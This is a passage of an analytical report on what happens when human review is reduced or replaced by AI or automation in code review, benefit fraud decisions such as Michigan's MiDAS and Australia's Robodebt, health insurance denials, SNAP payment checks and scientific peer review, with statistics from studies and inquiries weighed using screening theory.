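The agents' detection was up to 25.5% lower on two large private codebases belonging to one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of other code or of the project. The agents also missed more bugs in large changes, which is a concern for companies where AI is making pull requests bigger. Human reviewers were better than the agents at catching problems that would make code hard to maintain,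 but worse at catching severe bugs.

A newer benchmark looks much less favourable to AI. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the best of nine systems detected only about a third of known defects, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, detected 8.1%. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers should assist people and not decide what gets merged. But they tested older or smaller models, and all of their defects had already escaped review. The two benchmarks roughly agree on GPT-5 mini, a small model tested in both, which found 34% of the defects in this one and 33% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed in the other. The choice of model therefore seems to explain much of the difference between the benchmarks. Useful comments could also mislead buyers, since 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful even though it rarely found the known defect.

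In everyday use, developers act on AI comments less often than on human ones. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions added more complexity and more code than the adopted human ones. Over 95% of AI comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, whereas people also asked why the author had chosen a design, requested tests and explained how the project works.

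Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, report a much higher figure, with developers marking about 71% of 54,713 AI comments as resolved. Marking a comment as resolved takes one click and requires no code change, while Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion only if it ended up in the merged code. When developers explained leaving a comment unresolved, the most common reasons were that the AI was wrong or that the design was deliberate. As long as AI comments are only advice, a wrong one takes a little of the developer's time. If merging required the AI's approval, some of these mistakes would cause false rejections.

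*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compares how often projects merged AI-written pull requests with different reviewers. Projects merged 45% of the 281 that only an AI had reviewed and 68% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. People may not bother to review changes they don't want, so the difference doesn't show that AI reviewers block good changes. The paper attributes the difference to noisy AI comments, but it measured noise only in requests that projects had closed without merging, so it can't show that merged ones had less of it.

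In a 2025 survey of 609 developers by Qodo, a company that sells an AI reviewer, 81% of those using AI review reported better quality. This is weak evidence, because Qodo profits from a favourable answer and respondents gave impressions rather than counts of defects.

Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily save human work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers whose projects began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 whose projects did not. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and handled 14% more comments on each. People submitted more changes at first and later fewer than in the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts, mostly simple scripts rather than AI agents, kept rising. When Copilot had reviewed changes, projects merged those from people slightly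 faster and those from automated accounts more slowly. Maintainers chose whether to adopt the tool, so other changes in their projects may explain part of the result. But the result fits screening theory's prediction that a new review process also affects which proposals arrive.

### How to weigh a reported failure

Individual failures attract more attention than these statistics but are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues mention that the project behind cURL, an open-source tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security holes in January 2026 after a flood of poor AI-generated reports. People were still reading every report, and the bad ones used up the time they needed for good ones. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described "days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". That suggests a loss of understanding, which may make failures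 last longer even if it doesn't make them more common.

An outage that follows a change no person had read is more direct evidence, but it doesn't show that a reviewer would have prevented the outage. Human reviewers had missed half of the confirmed bugs that Yang and colleagues collected. To estimate the effect of the missing review, a company would need to compare outages per change for similar changes with and without review. Requiring human sign-off again is a natural response to an outage, but a company that reacts to outages alone may require too much review, because outages are visible to everyone while the good changes that sign-off delays are not. And if the same people have to sign off on three times as many changes, they may approve most of them without comment.

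### How tests and rollback change the calculation

Software companies have two protections that a screening clinic lacks. Automated tests run a program on known inputs and block a change if the results are wrong, so fewer bad changes reach reviewers. Rollback returns a live system to its previous version, which reduces the harm done by bad changes that get through. Both therefore lower the cost-weighted odds, κ.

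In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 proposals were bad and a false acceptance cost five times as much as a false rejection, so κ was 2.1. Using one reviewer instead of two in series is better only when κ is below 0.85. If tests catch half of the bad changes and block no good ones, 150 bad changes remain and κ falls to 1.07. If engineers can also roll back half of the bad changes that get through, quickly enough to cut the cost of each from 5 to 1, the average cost of a false acceptance falls to 3 and κ falls to 0.64. That is below the threshold, so one reviewer is now better than two, even though neither reviewer's skill has changed.

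This example assumes that reviewers are as good at spotting bad changes that pass the tests as they are at spotting other bad changes, but the ones that pass are probably subtler. If each reviewer approves half of them instead of a quarter, the break-even value drops to 0.64 and the two arrangements are about equal. Tests also protect less if the same AI wrote both the change and the tests, because both may rest on the same misunderstanding of the task.

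Rolling back a faulty change doesn't always undo the harm it caused. It doesn't recover customer data that an intruder has copied, and it may not repair records that the change has overwritten. If only 5% of the changes to a payment system are bad, but accepting a bad change does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, κ is about 5.3, which justifies three serial reviewers by the earlier thresholds. Rollback also becomes harder as the volume of changes grows, since newer code may depend on the change that engineers want to undo.

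Xu and colleagues cite research in which AI-written code passed its tests but still contained security holes and problems that would make it hard to maintain. Revert counts also leave out these failures, so they could accumulate even at a company with good tests, fast rollback and a low revert rate. The case for human review is therefore strongest for changes to stored data, access rights and the basic design of a system, and weakest for changes that a test can check and an engineer can undo within minutes. Companies can apply this distinction with GitHub's option to let Copilot's approval count only for chosen files.

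## What happens when benefit and insurance decisions lose a human check?

A wrong decision about a benefit or an insurance claim mainly harms the claimant, so the organization has less reason to look for the mistake than a company whose software crashes. If the claimant doesn't appeal, the organization may never learn of the mistake. The most detailed records come from Michigan and Australia, where governments in the 2010s took people out of decisions about benefit claimants and later had to reopen or refund huge numbers of cases. Both schemes used fixed rules written by people, not modern AI, so they show what can happen when nobody checks a machine's findings, but not how accurate a current AI would be.

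### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency switched on MiDAS, a computer system that could detect, investigate and decide cases of suspected benefit fraud. The proposal was "this claimant committed fraud", so a false acceptance was a wrongful accusation and a false rejection was a fraud that went unpunished. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes the process:

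1. MiDAS compared claimants' benefits with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, MiDAS spread the wages evenly over all 13 weeks. Someone who had worked for a month, lost the job and then claimed benefits could therefore appear to have worked while claiming.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, which asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits.
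3. If no reply came within 10 days (online) or 14 days (by post), it recorded fraud. It did the same if the claimant ticked certain answers, such as "I needed the money", even if they had denied any intent to deceive.
4. It demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and could collect from tax refunds and wages.

Under Michigan law, fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. The system also searched six years of past claims, so it sent many questionnaires to people who no longer received benefits and might have moved or stopped checking their online accounts.

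A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff considered fraud findings too punitive and were reluctant to make them. In screening theory's terms, the staff had a high κ, meaning they thought a wrongful accusation did much more harm than a missed fraud. They therefore demanded strong evidence. Automating their work removed a reviewer and also lowered the standard of evidence. The agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average (Michigan Public, 2015).

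The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015 and then reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. The agency published the final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency had found fraud | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
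| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency overturned 43,928 fraud findings, about 70% of those it reviewed, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The more often quoted figure of 93% comes from an interim review of 22,427 automatic findings, which the Associated Press (2017) described.

The investigators may have stopped many unfounded accusations, even though 44% of their findings were later reversed. The table would not show this, because it includes only people the agency found guilty, not those the investigators cleared. Suppose 1,000 flagged cases reached investigators and 850 were unfounded, the same share as among the automatic findings. If the investigators confirmed all 150 sound accusations and 118 of the unfounded ones, they would have stopped 86% of the unfounded accusations,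 yet 44% of their findings would later be reversed.

That estimate is probably too generous, because the two groups of cases differed in other ways. The investigated cases had involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so they presumably included fewer people who had never seen the questionnaire. According to the court's opinion, the later review also overturned every finding based on a missing reply. This must have raised the reversal rate most among automatic findings, since a missing reply was their most common basis. The division between the groups is also unclear. The "computer program" group makes up 64% of the reviewed findings, but the agency estimated the share at only 14.8% under the definition of automatic decisions used in an earlier lawsuit.

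In most of the reversed cases, the agency still thought it had overpaid the claimant but found no intent to defraud, so a reversal does not mean that the claimant had done nothing wrong. The accusation of fraud in these cases was a false acceptance, but a finding of overpayment might have been correct.

### A bad rule or a missing person?

Halfway through its review of the fraud cases that staff had handled, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of 14,454 findings, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the finding had relied on quarterly wages spread evenly across the weeks, a method that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Excluding those cases lowers the reversal rate from 47.5% to about 20%.

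So most of the errors that got past staff came from a bad rule. Staff didn't catch them because, according to the court's opinion, they could be applying the same if-then rules as the computer even when they decided a case themselves. A reviewer who has to follow the machine's rule repeats its mistakes, so removing or reinstating that reviewer has little effect on the number of these errors.

The lack of a human investigator mattered more for determining intent. An unanswered questionnaire could not show that a claimant had lied, but an investigator could phone the claimant and ask. Of the reversals in cases handled by staff, 15% came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, so even the investigators had often not asked enough.

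### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid benefits. Each proposal was that a person had been overpaid and owed a debt, so a false acceptance meant demanding money the person didn't owe. According to the official inquiry, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the automation was a rigid set of business rules.

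The main rule was income averaging. The government took the annual income an employer had reported to the tax office and divided it evenly among the fortnights in the period, although the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and went on benefits, would appear to have earned $500 every fortnight, so the system could treat part of the benefit as an overpayment.

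The inquiry's overview, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), shows that the new rule and the removal of staff happened at different times, so the two changes can be considered separately.

| Period | Could averaged income alone lead to a debt? | Did staff handle the cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | Only in limited circumstances | Yes |
| 2015 pilot and manual version | Yes, if the person didn't respond | Yes |
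| Online version, from 2016 | Yes, if the person didn't respond or explain the difference | Mostly no |

Before 2015, a mismatch between tax and benefit records only started an investigation. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required more exact pay records from the employer. In the 2015 version, staff still handled cases, but they could raise a debt from the tax data if the person didn't respond. Only about 40% of people made contact during the pilots. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits system, lists this "manual intervention process" as the earliest version of Robodebt. The online version then removed most of the staff from the process. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of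 them.

The bad rule therefore came before the removal of human review, and a person who just applied it would have demanded the same money as the computer. Before 2015, officers protected people by collecting evidence before deciding. The inquiry still considered removing the human element a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. One reason is that the need for staff had limited how many people a bad rule could reach. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, while the online system sent about 20,000 notices a week.

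The larger volume also made accusations less reliable. Staff had previously reviewed the files with the biggest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The Commission thought these files had probably already yielded most of the recoverable money. As the scheme moved on to weaker cases, the odds that an accusation was wrong rose, and so did κ. Under screening theory, each case should have received more checking, but the scheme provided less.

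By January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online process had debts based on averaging. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. These sums don't give a false acceptance rate, because the government refunded every debt based even partly on averaging, and some of those people probably owed something.

### Can appeals replace an earlier check?

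Both schemes let people appeal. An appeal is a review layer that comes after the decision and operates only if someone asks for it. Suppose that a share *a* of wrongly accused people appeal and a share *s* of those appeals succeed. The share of wrongful accusations that stand is then

1 − a × s.

If an earlier reviewer approves false accusations with probability b, a share b of them will stand. With b = 0.25, as in the earlier examples, appeals correct as many errors as the reviewer only if three-quarters of all wrongly accused people appeal and win, so at least three-quarters would have to appeal even if judges made no mistakes.

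In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, and the later review overturned 43,928 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal had succeeded, appeals would have corrected only about a tenth of the wrongful findings. This was partly because many claimants didn't hear of the accusation until after the 30-day appeal deadline. The notices didn't mention that late appeals were possible for good cause, and MiDAS kept sending letters to addresses after earlier ones had been returned.

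The appeal system also ran short of capacity, with a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). Automation can let an agency make many more decisions without hiring staff, but judges still have to hear each appeal individually.

An organization can learn from appeals that its rule is wrong. In Michigan, judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed. In Australia, a tribunal member concluded on 8 March 2017 that income averaging was unlawful because it didn't provide enough evidence of a debt. The department didn't appeal the decision or change the scheme, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). It corrected the cases that people won and kept averaging other people's income until November 2019. The tribunal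 didn't publish its first-level decisions, so others in the same position couldn't easily learn of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant first-level decisions, giving people a clear path to review, and pausing debt collection during a dispute.

That last recommendation matters because an appeal can't always undo the harm of a wrong decision. When an agency has wrongly taken someone's tax refund, returning the money makes up for some of the harm, though people in Michigan waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement (University of Michigan's Ford School, 2024). A patient who wins an appeal after three months without care can't get those months of care back. Appeals are a reasonable substitute for an earlier check only when people learn of decisions promptly, can contest them easily and lose little while they wait.

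Appeals also correct errors mainly in one direction. As in parallel review, an appeal gives a rejected claim a second chance of approval, which can reduce false rejections. But people rarely appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received, so appeals rarely reveal false acceptances, which here are wrongly paid claims.

### AI and health insurance denials

The best-known dispute about AI in health insurance concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that UnitedHealth Group used in connection with care after a hospital stay. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the US government's health coverage, mainly for older people. The proposal being judged here is to pay for a patient's care, so refusing to pay for care that the plan should cover is a false rejection.

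*Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that plaintiffs in a lawsuit allege that patients who appealed won reversals of more than 90% of claim denials and more than 80% of refusals to authorize care in advance. The first figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it can't establish that the AI has "a 90% error rate", as social media posts have claimed. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, and patients appeal 50 and win 45. The reversal rate is 90%, but the share of all 1,000 denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 4.5%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to 99.5%, if every one was wrong.

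The reversal rate may differ from the overall error rate, depending on who appeals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher. But very ill patients may give up even when they are right, and the reversal rate then leaves out their cases. A reversal may also rest on medical records that the insurer didn't have when it first decided, so the insurer may have judged the available evidence correctly.

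Michigan is one of the few places where we can compare appealed decisions with those that nobody appealed. About 92% of the appealed fraud findings did not stand as issued, including cases that judges dismissed or sent back to the agency. The agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody appealed. The results of appeals therefore overstated the error rate somewhat, but most of the errors were never appealed. Judges upheld only 21% of appealed decisions that didn't involve fraud, so a high reversal rate is not by itself evidence of automatic accusations. We could likewise learn more about the nH Predict algorithm from its figures if we could compare them with reversals of similar denials made without it.

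The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that it has survived a major challenge. In March 2026, a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about the nH Predict algorithm. These could show how often staff departed from the algorithm's predictions, which matters more for error rates than whether a person formally signed the denials.

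### Laws that require a person to decide

In November 2015, the US Department of Labor found that Michigan had broken federal law by deciding that unemployment claimants had lied without having staff assess their credibility and intent. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had stopped the practice three months earlier, and a 2017 court settlement made the change binding, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). A new state law also barred the agency from finding fraud without human verification, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

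Michigan's published figures don't show how this requirement affected error rates. The large review covered only findings made before the change. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions, but that figure covers every kind of case, and only those that reached a judge. A proper comparison would require re-examining a sample of the newer fraud findings, including ones nobody appealed.

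The earlier staff-handled cases suggest that the effect of human review depends on what the law requires the reviewer to do. A rule requiring only that a human verify each finding would have allowed staff to confirm accusations based on averaged wages. The Labor Department also asked for an assessment of credibility, which requires hearing the claimant's side. Similarly, an insurer could meet a signature requirement by having a doctor approve the algorithm's denials in bulk, but a doctor who has to examine the patient's records might notice what the algorithm missed. Either requirement limits volume somewhat, since someone has to spend time on each case.

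### AI flags in food assistance

AI can also help an agency decide where to add human checks. States have a strong incentive to try this in SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, they will have to pay part of the cost of benefits if their payment errors, including both overpayments and underpayments, reach 6% of the money they issue. Here, the proposal is to pay a household a certain amount, and a false acceptance is a payment of the wrong amount.

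Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, used a simulation to compare three ways of choosing what an experienced reviewer should double-check before the state pays. No AI read real case files, and the results depend on assumed success rates.

- With *risk scores alone*, a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error. Reviewers search chosen parts of the riskiest cases, such as earned income. Each part takes 10 minutes, and they have a 50% chance of correcting the errors in it.
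- With *AI flags alone*, a language model reads every file and points to specific discrepancies. It flags 80% of the errors that it could in principle detect, and 80% of its flags are real. Reviewers spend 5 minutes on each flag and correct 80% of the real errors.
- With *combined review*, reviewers check all the flags first, then search the cases without flags in order of risk.

The AI can't detect information missing from the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Chohlas-Wood applied the three methods to 2024 government audit data for 48 states and the District of Columbia. Of these, 27 started at or above the 6% threshold, and the table shows how many of the 27 each method could bring below it.

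| Assumptions | AI flags alone | Risk scores alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 | 25 |
| AI can also detect unreported information | 27 | 25 | 27 |
| AI flags 60% of detectable errors, not 80% | 17 | 25 | 25 |
| Reviewers correct 60% of flagged errors, not 80% | 17 | 25 | 24 |
| Ordinary searches succeed 80% of the time, not 50% | 19 | 27 | 27 |

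All three methods add a human layer, so the simulation doesn't test removing one from the existing process. But under the main assumptions, seven fewer jurisdictions would reach the target if people reviewed only the cases the AI flagged than if they used combined review. In the simulation for Massachusetts, the error rate was still above 6% after reviewers had checked every flagged case, because too many of the remaining errors didn't show up in the files.

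Risk scores alone met the target in almost as many jurisdictions as combined review, but typically cost about seven times as much. Much of combined review's cost advantage comes from assuming that checking a flag takes half as long as an ordinary search and succeeds more often. When ordinary searches succeeded 80% of the time, risk scores alone cost 2.8 times as much. The starting error rates were also a few percentage points lower than the official ones in most places, which made the target easier to meet.

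The simulation leaves out some of the harm an extra review layer can do. In it, a false flag takes five minutes of a reviewer's time but never leads the reviewer to change a correct payment. The audit data cover only households that received benefits, so they can't show whether the extra checks would lead a state to refuse eligible applicants. Chohlas-Wood warns that reviews could delay payments or burden people with requests for more documents, and recommends measuring these effects in real trials. A state that looked only at its payment error rate could reach 6% while turning away more people who qualify.

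Combined review performed worse when reviewers failed to correct flagged errors than when the AI missed errors. Reviewers checked only the flag in flagged cases, while unflagged cases could still get an ordinary search. An alternative design that also let reviewers search the unflagged parts of flagged cases brought all 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, though usually at a higher cost.

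## Can fewer human reviewers and more AI keep bad papers out of science?

AI makes papers less work to write as well as to review. If submissions grow faster than the number of referees, each paper gets less human attention, even if nobody decides to remove a review layer. In this section, the proposal is to publish a paper, so a false acceptance means publishing a bad paper and a false rejection means turning down a good one.

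Most of the evidence comes from machine learning, where researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences. Typically, three or four reviewers score each paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair then recommends a decision. Some of these conferences publish their reviews or run experiments on their own reviewing.

### How consistent are human referees?

The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading conference, have twice sent about a tenth of their submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) describe the first experiment, which they ran in 2014, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

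| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. Random decisions would have made that 77% in 2021, so the committees did much better than chance.

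These figures measure inconsistency, which doesn't translate directly into an error rate. If every paper were clearly good or clearly bad, each disagreement would contain exactly one mistake, and the 2021 committees would have made at least 203 mistakes in 1,764 decisions, or 11.5%. The true figure could be much higher, because the experiment doesn't reveal papers that both committees misjudged. It could also be lower, because many papers are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. When the organizers asked chairs about the disputed papers, the chairs called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, defended their own committee in 45% and sided with the other one in 7%. Some disputes involved plain errors, such as a faulty proof that only one committee had noticed.

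Half the accepted list can change even when committees broadly agree about quality. In 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.59. Arbuzov calculates that at that correlation, if each committee accepts roughly its top 23% of papers, each will reject about 49% of the papers the other accepts. This matches the experiment, but we can't tell from it whether the committees shared a bias, because a shared bias would also raise the correlation.

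The experiments also provide a standard for judging AI. An AI that disagreed with a human committee on 23% of papers would match its decisions as often as a second human committee did.

### More papers and fewer reviews of each

Submissions to ICML, another large conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after the launch of ChatGPT. Most of the increase came from manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to reject without review. Another journal limited the number of submissions per author after its submissions tripled in a year.

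*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) examines how growth affected decisions at ICLR, a conference that publishes its reviews. It fits a statistical model to five years of first-round scores, then simulates a conference that accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average scores. The model defines a paper's quality as what its reviewers' scores have in common, so it doesn't count mistakes that all reviewers share as errors.

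| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed papers | 4,833 | 11,423 | 18,791 | 40,458 |
| Accepted papers that are truly in the top 32% | 67.5% | 64.8% | 63.9% | 58.5% |
| Chance of rejection for a paper in the top 10% | 13% | 16% | 17% | 25% |

In the earlier theoretical examples, removing a serial reviewer reduced one kind of error but increased the other. At a conference with a fixed number of places, weaker review increases both, because every bad paper accepted takes the place of a good one. If we call the top 32% of papers "good", the simulated 2027 conference accepts about 5,400 bad papers and rejects the same number of good ones.

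Careless reviewing doesn't seem to explain the decline up to 2025. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much in 2025 as in 2023, but the share of "clear accept" scores fell from 12.0% to 7.8%, and more papers clustered around the cut-off. In signal detection terms, d′ fell because good and bad papers had moved closer together. Reviewers may also have become more reluctant to give high scores. The data can't show whether AI caused either the growth or the clustering.

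The larger drop in 2027 had different causes. The average number of reviews per paper fell from 3.9 to 3.1, and the conference replaced its six-level rating scale with a four-level one. In the simulation, a fifth of all papers then tied at the cut-off. These changes account for 4.7 of the 5.4 percentage points lost since 2026.

At three hours per review, the first round for 2027 took about 188 working years. Restoring the missing reviews, which would bring the average back to 3.9 per paper, would take about another 50 working years and raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%. That is roughly 300 more good papers accepted, with about 330 hours of extra reviewing for each.

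### How a filter shortens the queue

A conference has a fixed deadline, so extra submissions tend to reduce the attention each paper gets. A journal can let papers wait instead. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, model a journal that receives good papers, technically flawed papers, and marginal papers, which are correct but unimportant. An AI filter rejects some of the flawed papers, and everything else goes to human reviewers. If M papers a month reach the reviewers, who can handle μ papers a month, the expected time in review is

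T = 1 / (μ − M).

Suppose reviewers can handle 10 papers a month and 9 arrive, so the average paper spends one month in review. If submissions rise 10%, to 9.9 a month, the average review time rises to ten months, because spare capacity shrinks from 1 paper a month to 0.1. If 10 or more arrive each month, the backlog grows without limit.

In the table, a flawed paper that reaches human reviewers is as likely to be accepted as a good one, and a marginal paper is half as likely. The filter catches 60% of flawed papers.

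| | Good, flawed and marginal papers submitted per month | Papers reaching reviewers | Time in review | Share of accepted papers that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4, 2 and 3 | 9 | 1 month | 53% |
| Submissions rise by 10% | 4, 2.5 and 3.4 | 9.9 | 10 months | 49% |
| The journal adds an AI filter | 4, 2.5 and 3.4 | 8.4 | 19 days | 60% |
| Marginal submissions rise further | 4, 2.5 and 4.9 | 9.9 | 10 months | 54% |

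The filter removes only 1.5 papers a month, but it cuts the wait from ten months to less than three weeks and improves what the journal publishes. Its main weakness, shown in the last row, is that it lets through marginal papers because they contain no technical errors, and enough of them will fill the queue again. Bichler and Gopal conclude that faster technical checking does not shorten delays if cheap writing tools bring in new papers faster than AI frees reviewers' time. A journal facing mostly marginal papers would gain more from an AI that could judge importance.

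The formula simplifies the journal to a single queue, but real queues also lengthen steeply near full capacity. A more important assumption is that the filter never rejects a good paper. If it also rejected 5% of the good papers in the third row, the wait would fall from 19 days to 17 because fewer papers would reach the reviewers. A journal that judged its filter by waiting times would count these false rejections as an improvement.

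By making writing easier, AI can also change how authors in the model divide their time between substance and presentation. Human review encourages more substantive work than AI checks alone only if reviewers don't give polish too much weight relative to substance. The easier polish is to produce, the less weight reviewers can give it before that benefit disappears. Reviewers who were mildly impressed by good writing may have done little harm when it was hard to produce, but they could now draw effort away from research.

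### What AI reviewers catch, and what they flag wrongly

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten real psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. All eleven missed the same seven errors. We would expect almost no errors to escape every system if the systems missed errors independently, so this is another sign that AI reviewers share mistakes.

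All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something that a careful reader should notice was gone. In one paper, for example, Litvak removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. No system flagged this, although without the statement the authors might have run many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

Litvak measured how often AI reviewers miss a paper's flaws, but not how often they would object to a good paper. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were correct. The pooled systems made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, including duplicates.

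Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, then gave twelve AI systems copies with and without the planted errors. The table shows the two systems that caught the most errors. Skepthical, which the researchers built, combines several models with tools that look up cited papers and check calculations. GPT-5.5 worked alone from a detailed prompt.

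| | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation errors caught | 47% | 18% | 53% | 58% |
| Numerical errors caught | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematical errors caught | 74% | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| Other errors caught | 82% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| All errors caught | 71% | 61% | 77% | 81% |
| Flags on clean copies that were clearly false | 3% | 3% | 4% | 13% |

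Most of the twelve systems had false-alarm rates below 10%. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Giving one coding agent detailed instructions instead of a one-sentence request raised its detection rate by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 in machine learning, with the same model and tools.

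The false-alarm rates are the share of flags that were false, not the share of papers wrongly flagged. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three were clearly false. The others were ambiguous or pointed to problems in the original papers. A journal that automatically rejected every flagged paper would therefore probably reject nearly all of them, including good papers with small, fixable faults. To use such a system as a filter, the journal would also need a way to decide which faults are serious enough for rejection. AI models judged most of the results in both tests, and Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check the detections for only one paper.

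A high detection rate is of little use if the false-alarm rate is just as high. Bichler and Gopal cite a test in which referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

Neither planted-error test included human reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. If that is at all typical, human review is a weak defence against technical errors, and an AI check could reduce them substantially. The benchmarks don't test whether AI can judge novelty or importance, the qualities that separate marginal papers from good ones.

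### Do reviewers who use AI accept more papers?

Many reviewers already use AI on their own initiative. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) estimated, using detection software, that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with AI assistance. When a paper received both human and AI-assisted reviews, the AI-assisted scores were on average 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale.

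The researchers estimated the effect on acceptance by matching papers on similar topics that had the same number of reviews and identical scores on all but one. That review was AI-assisted for one paper and human for the other. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and 4.9 points more likely if their other scores were borderline. Reviewers chose whether to use AI, so lenient reviewers may simply have been more likely to use it.

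The leniency seems to benefit mainly weak papers. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs, using a separate human review to indicate each paper's quality. AI-assisted reviews scored weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but the gap disappeared for strong papers. In screening theory's terms, b rises while g stays about the same. At a conference with a fixed number of places, some weak papers will then displace better ones.

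Reviews written entirely by AI distinguished even less between good and bad papers. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or 7, whatever their quality. But when it read the human reviews and acted as area chair, it accepted only 19% of papers, compared with 47% in the actual decisions. Because the model was lenient as a reviewer and strict as an area chair, a conference would have to set its threshold separately for each role.

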